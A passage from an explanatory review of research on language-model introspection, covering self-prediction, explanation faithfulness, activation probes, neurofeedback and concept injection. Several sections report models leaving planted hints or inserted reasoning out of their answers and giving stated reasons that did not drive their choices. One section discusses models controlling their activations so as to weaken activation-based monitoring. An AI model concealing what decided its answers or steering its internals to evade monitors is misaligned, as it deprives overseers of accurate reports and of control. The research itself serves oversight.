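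Binder and colleagues acknowledge that a model could also succeed by simulating itself. If it is asked for the second letter of its reply to "Name a country", it might compute "Japan" in its middle layers and extract the "a" in later ones. Singh and colleagues conclude that self-simulation would meet their condition of privileged access but not their condition of second-order computation, since the model can use "Japan" without representing it as the answer it would give. Simulation would also explain the failures on long replies, because a model can't work out a whole paragraph in the few dozen layers it runs before producing its first word.

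### Is the outsider a fair comparison?

The second model may predict badly for reasons unrelated to introspection. If it was trained on different text, it has different knowledge and tendencies, which may make the first model's behaviour harder for it to learn. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) argue in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that a fair comparison needs a second model as similar to the first as possible. The best candidate has the same design and training data but started from different random weights.

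They tested 21 open models, from 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, without fine-tuning any of them. For pairs of sentences in which one is grammatical and the other isn't, they first measured which sentence the network itself made more probable:

ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂).

If the model gives the first sentence ten times the probability of the second, ΔDirect is log 10, or about 2.3. The researchers then asked the model in words which sentence was better English, with "1" and "2" as the possible answers. ΔMeta is the difference between the log-probabilities of these answers, averaged over both orders of the sentences.

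Song and colleagues correlated one model's ΔMeta with the other's ΔDirect for every pair of models, including each model paired with itself. Similar models should show a higher correlation even if neither can introspect, and every model is most similar to itself. Evidence of introspection would therefore be a higher correlation for self-pairs than similarity alone predicts.

Song and colleagues found no such rise. On the 294 sentence pairs on which the models disagreed, the correlations never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched a very similar model's, and slightly worse than expected once the researchers accounted for similarity between models. The models answered the grammar questions with high accuracy, so they had understood them, but they apparently used knowledge partly separate from what they use to produce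 sentences.

This is good evidence that a model's grammar judgments aren't reports of its own probabilities. It is weaker evidence that the model couldn't report them, because the question was about English. A linguist who has learned a rule may apply it even where her own speech breaks it, and a model with access to its probabilities might likewise not use them. A second experiment partly meets this objection. The models chose which of two words better continued a text, and in two of the four sets of 1,000 items the text was nonsense or a random string of words, so there was no right answer. Self-pairs again had no advantage. But the models were still asked for the better word, not for the word they would produce.

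The sampling-temperature experiment by Song and colleagues has a different weakness. Models judged their own temperature no better than another model's, but they did no better than chance on both, even though every sentence was generated at a clearly low temperature (0.5 or below) or a clearly high one (1.5 or above). With accuracy at chance, the comparison was unlikely to reveal an advantage for either the model itself or an outside observer.

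The negative results don't contradict Binder and colleagues outright, because those experiments involved no fine-tuning, and Song and colleagues accept that larger, closed models might do better. The dispute is mostly about what the advantage means. Lindsey's middle position is that models do predict themselves better than they predict others, because each has access to its own learned abstractions, but that this doesn't show they are aware of their own processing. On that reading, similarity is how the advantage arises rather than a rival explanation of it.

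### Harder predictions

In later comparisons that asked for more than a character of a short reply, the model's advantage over an outside observer mostly disappeared. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a program that looks for odd behaviour in a model and then edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated a function's range in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters had the misleading names "max" and "min". When the program renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30.

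Each such experiment yields a question with a known answer, such as whether renaming the parameters would change the model's description. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on questions about themselves and about each other. The model trained on the other's behaviour did as well as the model trained on its own. In a related test, two Qwen models learned to predict the effects of edits on themselves about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had read the same transcripts but had not been trained on either model. The Qwen models were fairly accurate about themselves, but a capable reader could probably have worked out anything they got right.

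*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) likewise found no consistent advantage for models that explained their own behaviour over models that explained another model's. The explainer's general capability mattered at least as much as whether it was explaining its own behaviour.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that an outside observer predicted models' behaviour better than the models themselves did. The models predicted how often they would behave in certain ways on a test. With only an abstract description of the test, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with their measured behaviour. A record of their past behaviour raised this to 0.19, and seeing the exact questions raised it to 0.24. Claude Sonnet 4, given the same records of other models' behaviour, reached 0.28. The models also made no better use of their own record than of another model's, although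 any inside knowledge of these tendencies should have given them an advantage with their own.

This pattern fits the simulation account. A model can work out a one-word answer while it reads the question, and then report that answer's second letter. It can't rerun a long conversation with an altered prompt, or estimate from a single pass how often it would misbehave across hundreds of questions. For those predictions it has to rely on general knowledge about models, which an outsider can also have.

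### Preferences and habits that training instilled

Researchers can also give a model a property that nobody could guess and then ask the model about that property. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters, each facing one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos. The options differed on five attributes, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute. The character preferred the option with the higher total of weight times value.

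Suppose Macbeth's weights were +60 for ceiling height and −80 for natural light, and ignore the other three attributes. A condo that scores 0.5 for height and 0.9 for light gets 30 − 72 = −42. One that scores 0.3 and 0.1 gets 18 − 8 = 10, so Macbeth chooses the condo with the lower ceiling and less light. The training data contained 50 such choices for each character but not the weights.

Plunkett and colleagues then estimated the weights that each model actually used, from 5,000 new choices, and asked the model in separate conversations how heavily it was weighting each attribute. The reports had these correlations with the weights in use:

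| Model asked for its weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before any of this training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row rules out common sense as the main explanation. The models also couldn't have inferred the weights by rereading their choices, because they made the choices and reported the weights in separate conversations. In people, the highest correlation anyone has found between reported and actual weights is about 0.80, according to Plunkett and colleagues.

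Training on reports also helped with 100 new characters, whose preferences the models had never learned. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This result is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because the weights came from the model's ordinary beliefs about what such characters would like, and another model with similar beliefs might guess many of them. Even in the main experiment, the outside model had seen none of the choices. A model that had seen them could have estimated the weights, as the researchers did.

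Betley and colleagues (2025) had earlier shown something similar for broad habits. They fine-tuned models on examples of risky choices, or on insecure computer code, without describing the habit. The models could then describe it, for instance by saying that the code they wrote was insecure. Song and colleagues suggest that the original training data may already have linked unsafe code with descriptions of people who write it, so that learning to write such code made those descriptions more likely. Plunkett and colleagues raise the possibility that training a model to take risks also trains it to describe itself as a risk-taker.

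*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) makes these explanations more plausible. It reproduced the effect with a single rank-1 adapter, about the smallest change that fine-tuning can make to a weight matrix. Such an adapter can only add varying amounts of one fixed vector to the matrix's output. Adding a single vector to the activations also recovered the full effect. A vector that pushes the network towards risk could well make it more likely both to choose the gamble and to describe itself as "bold". The description would then be true and have the same cause as the habit, even though no part of the network had observed the habit. The vectors were also specific to one domain, which is further evidence against a general ability to self-observe.

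Reports of this kind show stored self-knowledge, which is different from monitoring. Knowing that you are an impatient person is a different ability from noticing that you are losing your patience now, and someone could have either without the other. Macbeth's weights are a lasting property of the fine-tuned network, which could retrieve them as it retrieves the capital of France. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether their models introspected, and Singh and colleagues offer stored self-knowledge as an alternative explanation of the result.

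An experimenter could distinguish self-monitoring from stored knowledge by temporarily changing the decision process. If an added vector made Macbeth prefer bright rooms for one choice only, a model that monitored its decision would report the new preference, while one that relied on stored knowledge would report the old one. Fine-tuning can't provide this test because it changes the stored knowledge along with the behaviour.

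### Explanations of a particular answer

When a user asks a model why it gave a particular answer, the model may describe how such answers are usually produced rather than how it produced that one. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the units and carrying the one. Its training text contains many explanations of addition like this. Nisbett and Wilson found a similar error in people's explanations of their own behaviour.

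Tracing circuits is laborious, so most researchers test explanations by whether they help someone to predict the model. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models short descriptions of people and asked for a judgment, such as whether a patient had heart disease, along with an explanation. Other models then predicted the first model's judgment on a similar case that differed in at most two features. They did this once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

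NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, it removes 10 of the 30 percentage points of error, and the score is 33%. Every model's explanations helped, with scores from 11% to 37%. The models included GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families.

Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to another family. If any sensible explanation worked equally well, the score shouldn't have changed.

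| Family | Own explanation | Another family's explanation | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every family, models explained themselves better than outside models did, even when the outside model was stronger. Access to written reasoning can't be the whole cause, because the Gemma models had no written reasoning. This is the best recent evidence for an insider's advantage, but the outsider's explanation still provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. Mayne and colleagues also took outsiders only from other families, so the objection about similarity applies in full. Two models can agree that a patient is ill while giving different weight to age, and each will naturally explain the answer by the features it tends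 to weigh. A very similar model might have explained the answer just as well as the model itself. Until someone tests this, the result supports Lindsey's middle position at least as well as it supports introspection.

The average also includes some bad failures. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, a car could kill four men by going straight on or four women by swerving. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men. The principle it had stated was coherent but evidently hadn't determined its choice.

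Training models to give better explanations has had mixed results. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models on explanations that experiments had supported, then tested the models' new explanations on fresh cases. The new explanations helped weak models predict behaviour but misled strong ones, because the explanations' confident, specific claims about prompt edits were often wrong. The Qwen models may have learned to imitate well-supported explanations faster than they learned to produce them.

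### Written reasoning and hidden hints

Researchers test whether a reasoning model's written working shows what decided its answer by planting a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B when the hint is there, the hint influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written working mentions the hint.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) collected 10,506 such cases from open-weight models. The written reasoning mentioned the hint in about 88% of them, but the final answer mentioned it in only about 33%. In 55% of cases the hint appeared only in the reasoning, and in 12% it appeared in neither. A user who sees only the answer would therefore usually not learn that the hint had decided it.

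Even the higher figure is uncertain, because the study relied on keyword searches, and a model can mention a hint without admitting that it mattered. Results also depend heavily on the grader. In *Lie to Me* (2026), a pipeline based partly on keywords rated 82.6% of the reasoning as faithful, while Claude Sonnet, acting as judge, rated 69.7% as faithful. The two graders differed by 43 points on hints that tempt a model to agree with someone. Rates also varied considerably between models. Researchers can't compute comparable rates for many closed models because the developers don't publish the raw reasoning.

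Low disclosure doesn't necessarily mean poor self-knowledge. When the hint appears in the reasoning but not in the answer, the network has the relevant text in its context and leaves it out. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) shows this more directly. The experimenters inserted their own reasoning into a model's, which reliably changed its answers, and then asked the model about the influence. Models rarely acknowledged it, and almost never did when the inserted reasoning was extreme and obviously responsible for the answer. Qwen3-235B disclosed plausible insertions much more often, but it disclosed extreme ones only 17.9% of the time.

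Anyone who read that working could have named the cause, so the models didn't need privileged access to name it. When a model doesn't name it, post-training may have taught it to give respectable reasons instead, or it may not connect the question with the earlier text. Disclosure rates depend on both what a model can find out about itself and what it tends to report.

High disclosure would be equally hard to interpret, because a model could score well by mentioning every hint in its prompt without knowing which ones had changed its answer. A better test is to ask the model whether its answer would change if the hint were removed, and to include cases in which the hint made no difference. Karvonen and colleagues found that training models on their prompt-edit questions made them much better at this, even though the training included no planted hints. But they also cite a training method by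 Hase and Potts that gained 35 percentage points on planted hints and only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. Hints are also becoming less useful as a test because, as Mayne and colleagues point out, newer models follow them less often, and researchers can't tell whether a model would have admitted following a hint that it ignored.

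## Reading self-monitoring signals from activations

A model's statements about itself may reflect its training more than its current state, so some researchers look for self-monitoring in its activations instead. Their work gives the most detailed account so far of how a model comes to answer "I don't know" when a user asks about an obscure organ builder.

### How a model recognises a name

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked two small Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then compared the activations at the last token of known and unknown names.

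For this they used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation vector x into a few parts from a large dictionary of directions:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector, each d is a fixed direction, and most of the coefficients a are zero for any given input. A direction is active when its coefficient is above zero. Ferrando and colleagues looked for directions that were active on many unknown names and few known ones, or the reverse, and found the best ones in the middle layers. One was active on the invented player Wilson Brown, the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the altered film title "20 Angry Men". Another was active on LeBron James and "12 Angry Men".

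These directions affect whether the model answers. When the researchers added the unknown-name direction to the activations of Gemma 2 2B's chat version, the model declined nearly every question about unknown names, and also one about a famous player. Adding the known-name direction made it invent facts about Wilson Brown. The added vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream's vector, so these results don't show how strongly the directions act in ordinary use. But the model also declined far less often when the researchers altered its weights so that no layer could write to the unknown-name direction. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

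The autoencoders were trained on the base model, so Gemma's activations apparently differed between familiar and unfamiliar names before anyone trained it to decline questions. Post-training then connected this signal to refusals. The signal also affects recall. Some attention heads in later layers normally retrieve facts from the name's position, and the unknown-name direction reduced their attention to that position.

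In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that the model declines to answer by default. Any question to the assistant activates a group of "can't answer" directions, and an unfamiliar name such as Michael Batkin strengthens them. When the question is which sport Michael Jordan plays, directions for known names and known answers suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model outputs "Basketball". When the researchers asked the same question about Batkin and activated the directions for known names, the model named a seemingly random sport.

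The circuit also explains some invented answers. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. His name was familiar enough to weakly activate the known-name directions, which suppressed the default refusal even though the model apparently couldn't recall a paper. When the researchers strongly inhibited these directions, the model declined to answer. But they probably found only part of the mechanism, because activating the unfamiliar-name directions didn't make the model decline the question about Jordan.

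This looks much like the human feeling of knowing, which also seems to follow the familiarity of the question. The circuit depends on what this particular model has learned, so it does more than apply a fixed rule about rare names. It also passes one of the tests that Singh and colleagues propose for second-order computation, since later processes use its signal to decide whether to answer. But in the Karpathy case, where the model recognized the name without knowing the answer, the circuit followed familiarity. This suggests that its signal is closer to a measure of name familiarity than of knowledge of the answer.

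The signal also affects the model's reports less than its behavior. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Adding the known- or unknown-name direction changed this only slightly.

They found another direction, in an earlier Gemma model, that is more closely related to the answer. Its strength just before the model replied separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. However, it was also active on news text, such as a report that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation". It may represent the general idea that something is unknown, which doesn't require the model to assess its own knowledge.

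### Readable signals that a model may not use

Researchers can often decode information from a network's activations that the network doesn't use. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect six states they call metacognitive, including self-assessed capability and awareness of being evaluated. For two Qwen3 models, the probes were at least 99% accurate on each state.

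However, the labels came from the wording of the prompts. A prompt that called the model a mathematical expert counted as high self-assessed capability, and one that called it a small model that often makes mistakes counted as low. In the smaller of these two models, a probe could already distinguish these prompts with 90% accuracy after the first layer, so it may have detected little more than the words.

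Adding some of these directions changed behaviour. In Qwen3-14B, the high-capability direction raised accuracy on mathematics problems from 25% to 44%. The direction for audience expertise had almost no effect, even though probes could read it nearly perfectly in the larger models.

### Neurofeedback

In human neurofeedback, people see a live score computed from their brain activity, such as a measure of fear while they look at pictures of spiders, and try to change it. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted this to language models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, using sentences that describe moral or immoral behaviour. Their method has four steps:

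1. Choose a direction in the activations of one layer. This is either the direction that best separates moral from immoral sentences or a principal component. The first principal component is the direction along which the activations vary most, and each later one accounts for less of the variation.
2. Run the model on many sentences. For each one, average the activations over its tokens and measure how far the average lies along the direction. Label the sentence 1 if this score is high and 0 if it is low.
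3. Show the model a set of labelled sentences without explaining the labels.
4. Ask the model to predict the label of a new sentence, or to shift its own activations towards a given label. In the "explicit" control task, it writes a new sentence. In the "implicit" one, the experimenters supply the sentence, so the model can't change its activations by choosing different words.

Llama 3.1 8B predicted the labels better as it saw more examples. It did best on the moral direction, and better on early principal components than on late ones, but much worse than an ideal observer could have done with the same activations. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor a "metacognitive space" with far fewer dimensions than their full activation space.

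They measured control as the gap between the average scores under the two instructions, divided by the spread of the scores. Explicit control was also strongest for the moral direction, and weaker for late principal components than for early ones. Control of the moral direction generally increased with model size and layer depth, and it was stronger in Llama models than in Qwen models of similar size. Llama 3.1 70B could sometimes push its scores beyond their normal range. Implicit control showed a similar pattern but was much weaker, and close to zero in early layers.

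One of their results suggests that this control was imprecise. Prompts that targeted an early principal component usually moved the activations along it less than prompts that targeted other directions did.

### What the input gives away

The labels come from the model's activations, which depend on the sentences. If most sentences with label 1 describe kind acts, a model can label a new sentence by judging whether the act is kind, as any other reader could. Singh and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways.

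They first trained simple classifiers on the input embeddings, the token vectors before the first layer processes them, so the classifiers had no access to any layer's activations. Given as many examples as the models, the classifiers predicted the labels that were based on the first principal component at least as well as Llama 3.1 8B and 70B did. Good performance on this task therefore doesn't require privileged access.

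For the moral direction, they shuffled the moral labels before fitting the direction. This still produced a definite direction in the model's activations, so a model that could monitor those activations might predict the new labels perfectly, even though the labels no longer matched anything meaningful in the sentences. Accuracy fell close to the majority-class baseline, the score from always giving the more common label.

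These controls undermine the original evidence, but they do much less to show that models can't monitor their activations. A person who can tell that she is afraid probably couldn't report an arbitrary weighted sum of her neurons' activity. Singh and colleagues accept that a different version of the task might demonstrate privileged access. Ji-An and colleagues don't claim that neurofeedback reveals any metacognitive ability beyond what models already show when they learn from examples in a prompt.

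### Reporting which belief is stronger

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) tested one item on a published list of possible indicators of consciousness. The item requires a system to update its beliefs in response to metacognitive monitoring. They stress that meeting it wouldn't prove that a model is conscious.

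A typical prompt includes the claim that, according to Encyclopedia Britannica, the capital of France is New York, and then asks for the capital. The experimenters record the model's activations while it reasons about this. They insert each activation into a separate run of the model, in place of the x in "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and check which city the resulting text mentions. The dominance of "Paris" is the share of activations that produce a mention of Paris, so if 900 of 2,000 do, its dominance is 0.45.

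The difference in dominance between the two answers predicted the model's final answer in 90% of cases, while counting how often each answer appeared in the written reasoning predicted it in 73%. So the measure captures something about how the model reaches its decision. To test monitoring, the experimenters sorted the dominance scores into low, middle and high, showed the model 30 labelled questions, and asked it to label others.

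Singh and colleagues then trained classifiers on only the input embeddings of two names, without the false claim or its source. In one version the names were the subject of the question and the false answer ("France" and "New York"), and in the other they were the true and false answers. Random guessing would be right about a third of the time.

| Label to predict | Model's own accuracy | Classifier with subject and false answer | Classifier with true and false answers |
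|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, dominance of true answer | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3 70B, dominance of false answer | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 27B, dominance of true answer | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 27B, dominance of false answer | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

The comparison shows that the names alone contain enough information to reach the models' accuracy. But the models may not have used the same information as the classifiers, since they learned from only 30 examples while the classifiers learned from 450. Singh and colleagues suspect that how common the names are explains the result, which would make this another case of the rule about rare names.

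Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also had each of two models predict labels computed from its own activations and labels computed from the other model's. On 356 questions where the two models' dominance scores disagreed, both predicted their own labels better. This is evidence that the models relied on more than features that every model would find in the prompt.

But the two models have also learned different things about each name, which could affect both their dominance scores and their predictions without any monitoring. Singh and colleagues raise a similar concern about studies that train models to describe their own activations. They argue that a model naturally works with its own representations, while an outside model first has to translate them. In all 356 disagreements, one answer was clearly dominant in Gemma and neither was clearly dominant in Llama, so a general tendency of each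 model to prefer certain labels might also have contributed. Running the input-only classifiers on the same 356 questions would help show how much of the advantage requires access to activations.

In the other test, the experimenters left the text unchanged but added an activation that encoded the false answer while the model read the question. Gemma then labelled the false answer's dominance "high" 47% of the time, up from 17%. Across both models, such changes to the activations moved the predicted label by an average of 0.52 on the three-point scale, compared with 0.09 for an activation that encoded something unrelated, so a general disturbance can't explain the effect.

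The critics accept that the added activation influenced the prediction, but they don't think this shows monitoring. If the model was computing its label from the two names, changing its representation of one name would change the label too. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues largely agree. They had chosen the activation because, by their own measure, it contained the false answer, and they say ordinary processing of its content could have produced the shift. The reply "I am thinking about love" doesn't show monitoring either, for the same reason.

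The researchers also looked for control by telling Llama in some prompts to trust the user if the user's claim conflicted with its own knowledge, and in others to trust its own knowledge. Llama followed these instructions more often in high-conflict cases, where both answers were strong and about equally matched. When told to trust the user, for example, it adopted the false answer in 53% of high-conflict cases and 39% of low-conflict ones. The model may have detected the conflict and used the instruction to resolve it, as the researchers suggest. But an instruction would have more effect on a closely balanced decision even if nothing in the network represented the balance.

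### Control without a visible target

In the implicit control task, a model can't choose its words, but it can still infer from the examples what kind of sentence it should imitate. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (September 2026) points out that the model may prepare to write a morally good sentence, and that traces of this plan may remain in its activations while it processes the sentence the experimenters supplied. The paper therefore includes a test in which the conversation doesn't reveal the target.

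The researchers told the model to maximise a score while repeating one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, a probe read the activations and estimated the probability p that the sentence was, for example, positive rather than negative. In one condition, the score was 100p, rounded down, so positive activations earned more points. In another, the score was 100 minus that number, so negative activations earned more. A third condition gave random scores. If a model could control its activations, they should end up more positive in the first condition than the second.

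The experimenters tested two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen3 models on sentiment, morality and truth, at five depths in each network. They checked both the probe's reading and the model's own judgment of the sentence, which made 120 comparisons. The difference was statistically significant and in the right direction in 45 of these. Every effect was small, at less than half a standard deviation for the probe's reading, and the results varied by concept and model. Sentiment accounted for 24 of the 45 significant results and truth for only 8. Qwen3-8B accounted for 19, compared with 6 for the larger Qwen3-32B.

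Even 45 significant results are too many to dismiss as chance, but the scores themselves may have caused some of them. In the middle layer, the sentiment readings became more positive over the session in all three conditions, including the one with random scores. Scores would therefore have risen for a model rewarded for positive activations and fallen for one rewarded for negative activations. Text that reports rising scores may produce more positive activations than text that reports falling ones, which would also explain why the effect appeared mostly with sentiment.

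The outcome matters for oversight because if models could control their activations at will, developers could rely less on those activations to detect harmful behaviour. But the test was demanding, so failing it doesn't prove that models lack such control. The probes were right only 73% of the time on average, which made the scores noisy. Ji-An and colleagues also note that human neurofeedback usually takes hours or days, long enough for lasting changes in the brain, whereas a model's weights stay fixed throughout the conversation.

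## Experiments that insert a concept into a model's activations

A model's activations depend on its prompt, so the model can often describe its internal state correctly from the prompt alone. Lindsey avoided this problem by adding a vector for a concept to the activations of Anthropic's Claude models, without changing the prompt, and asking the models whether they noticed anything.

### How concept injection works

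To make a vector for "bread", Lindsey gave a model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded one layer's activations at the last position before the reply. He did the same with many other words and subtracted their average:

v = a(bread) − average of a(other words).

The subtraction removes what all these prompts share, such as the fact that a user is asking for information, and leaves roughly what is specific to bread. He then added a multiple of v to the residual stream at the same layer while the model processed a different prompt:

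h′ = h + αv.

The vector h is the model's activation without the injection, and α is the injection strength. In Claude Opus 4.1, injection worked best at strengths of 2 and 4, in a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.

The researchers told the model in the prompt that they could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so on half of the trials. They then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. The injection started just before this question and continued while the model wrote its reply. In one trial, the injected vector came from text in all capital letters, and Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed an injected thought related to loudness or shouting.

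Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the reply was coherent and claimed to detect something before naming the correct concept. At the best layer and injection strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials, and other Claude models succeeded less often. The released Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, which would be unlikely if the true false-alarm rate were 3% or more.

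It matters whether the model reports the injection before or after it mentions the concept, because a model pushed towards "bread" will probably mention bread sooner or later. It could then infer from its own text that something was wrong, as could anyone else who read the text. This happened in a trial with the concept "amphitheaters". The model denied detecting anything, likened its mental state to "my typical amphitheaters", and only then reported an injected thought. In a successful trial, the model reports the injection in its opening words, before its reply contains anything unusual. Singh and colleagues criticise the experiment on other grounds but accept that it meets their condition of privileged access, because the prompt is the same with and without the injection.

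Most trials failed. The model usually didn't report weak injections, and strong ones overwhelmed it, so that it might describe a speck of dust as if it could see one. In one failed trial, the injected concept was "ocean". The model denied detecting an injected thought but added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept had clearly influenced the reply, which shows that a concept can affect the output without the model detecting it.

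Lindsey also checked whether the models were claiming detection only as an excuse to talk about the concept. He changed the prompt to let a model talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials. Success depended on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, an injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had recognised the concept.

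### Disowning inserted words

In another experiment, Lindsey tested whether a model uses its earlier activations to tell its own words from someone else's. He showed the model a sentence and asked which word came to mind. He then filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to say it or had said it by accident. The models usually replied that it was an accident.

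He then repeated the test with the "bread" vector added to the activations while the model read the sentence before the inserted answer. At some layers, Opus 4.1 disowned the word significantly less often. It also made up reasons why bread had come to mind, much as Nisbett and Wilson's students did for choosing Tide. Adding a vector for an unrelated word didn't have the same effect, and neither did adding the "bread" vector after the inserted answer. The model's judgment must therefore have depended on results stored before the word appeared.

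Lindsey's explanation is that the model compares the word with its earlier intention, meaning its stored prediction of what it would say next. A simpler explanation is that the vector made bread seem relevant to the sentence. If the sentence had been about a bakery, any reader without access to the model's intentions might have taken "bread" for a deliberate answer. Comparing the injection with a sentence that really was about baking would help distinguish these explanations, but Lindsey didn't do this.

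This experiment is closer to ordinary use than the first one, because detecting text that users have written into a model's responses has practical value. The effect was strongest when Lindsey added the vector slightly over halfway through the network. Adding it at the layer that worked best for detecting injected thoughts had no effect, so the two abilities probably depend on different mechanisms.

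### A circuit that overrides a default "no"

Outside researchers can't examine Claude's activations, so most later studies use models with public weights. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the circuit that lets Google's Gemma 3 27B detect injected concepts. Lindsey also took part. The model detected about 39% of injections across 500 concepts, with no false alarms. The detection rate ranged from 97% for "trees" to 0% for "monuments".

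They broke the output of the feed-forward steps into features, which are directions in a large dictionary like the one that Ferrando and colleagues used. Two kinds of feature explained much of the behaviour:

- **Gate features**, in later layers, push the answer towards "no". They are most active when there is no injection.
- **Evidence carriers**, in the layers just after the injection, become more active as the injection gets stronger. Some respond to particular concepts, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite". They suppress the gates.

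Without an injection, the gates keep the answer at "no". An injected concept activates evidence carriers, which suppress the gates, allowing the model to answer "yes". The known-name circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku is similar in that the model declines by default unless other features suppress the refusal.

Macar and colleagues tested the gates by changing them directly. When they left the injection in place but reset the gates to their normal values, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the suppressed values into runs without an injection, the model claimed to detect one in up to 25.1% of cases. The evidence for the carriers is less complete. Resetting all the carriers they identified for the most important gate roughly doubled its activity, so these carriers suppress it. But there are hundreds of thousands of carriers, and resetting the highest-ranked ones reduced detection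 only modestly.

This circuit appears to come from post-training. The base version of Gemma answered "yes" on 42.3% of trials without an injection and about 40% of trials with one, so it didn't discriminate between them. To find out which stage of post-training makes the difference, the researchers tested OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers have published versions from each stage. The model didn't discriminate after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example replies, but it did after preference training, which raises the probability of the preferred reply in a pair relative to the rejected one.

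Macar and colleagues then trained the supervised version further in several ways. The table shows the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, so a model that can't tell whether a concept was injected should score about 0. A negative score means that the model claimed detection more often when there was no injection.

| Further training | Detection minus false alarms (percentage points) |
|---|---|
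| None | −11.5 |
| Preferred replies only | −13.5 |
| Pairs of preferred and rejected replies | +14.4 |
| Shuffled pairs | +0.6 |
| Reversed pairs | −21.8 |

The comparison between better and worse replies seems to matter more than what the replies are about. Every category of training data the researchers tried was enough by itself to produce some discrimination, and none was necessary. This supports Lindsey's guess that detection is a by-product of something models learn for another purpose, but it doesn't identify that purpose.

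In a test at a lower injection strength, weakening the post-trained Gemma model's refusal raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%, so most of the additional "yes" answers depended on a real injection. This counts against another, more sceptical explanation, that post-training only teaches the model to deny having unusual thoughts and an injection disrupts that denial. The explanation would fit an earlier result, in which the post-trained model answered "yes" to about 39% of injections, almost exactly as often as the base model did with or without one. But if it were correct, weakening the refusal should also have brought back the base model's false alarms.

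Macar and colleagues conclude that models have more of this ability than they normally display. As further evidence, they trained a single vector to improve Gemma's reports and added it permanently to the network. Detection of concepts that weren't in the training rose by about 75 points, without false alarms. Performance still depended on the injection layer in much the same way as before, so they think the vector mainly amplifies an existing mechanism rather than adding a new one. If so, Singh and colleagues' objection to models trained for the task doesn't apply to this result.

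### A signal that fades before the output

If a model detects an injected concept but answers "no" by default, researchers may still find signs of the detection inside the network. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues looked for such signs in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, removing the injected concept before they asked the model about it.

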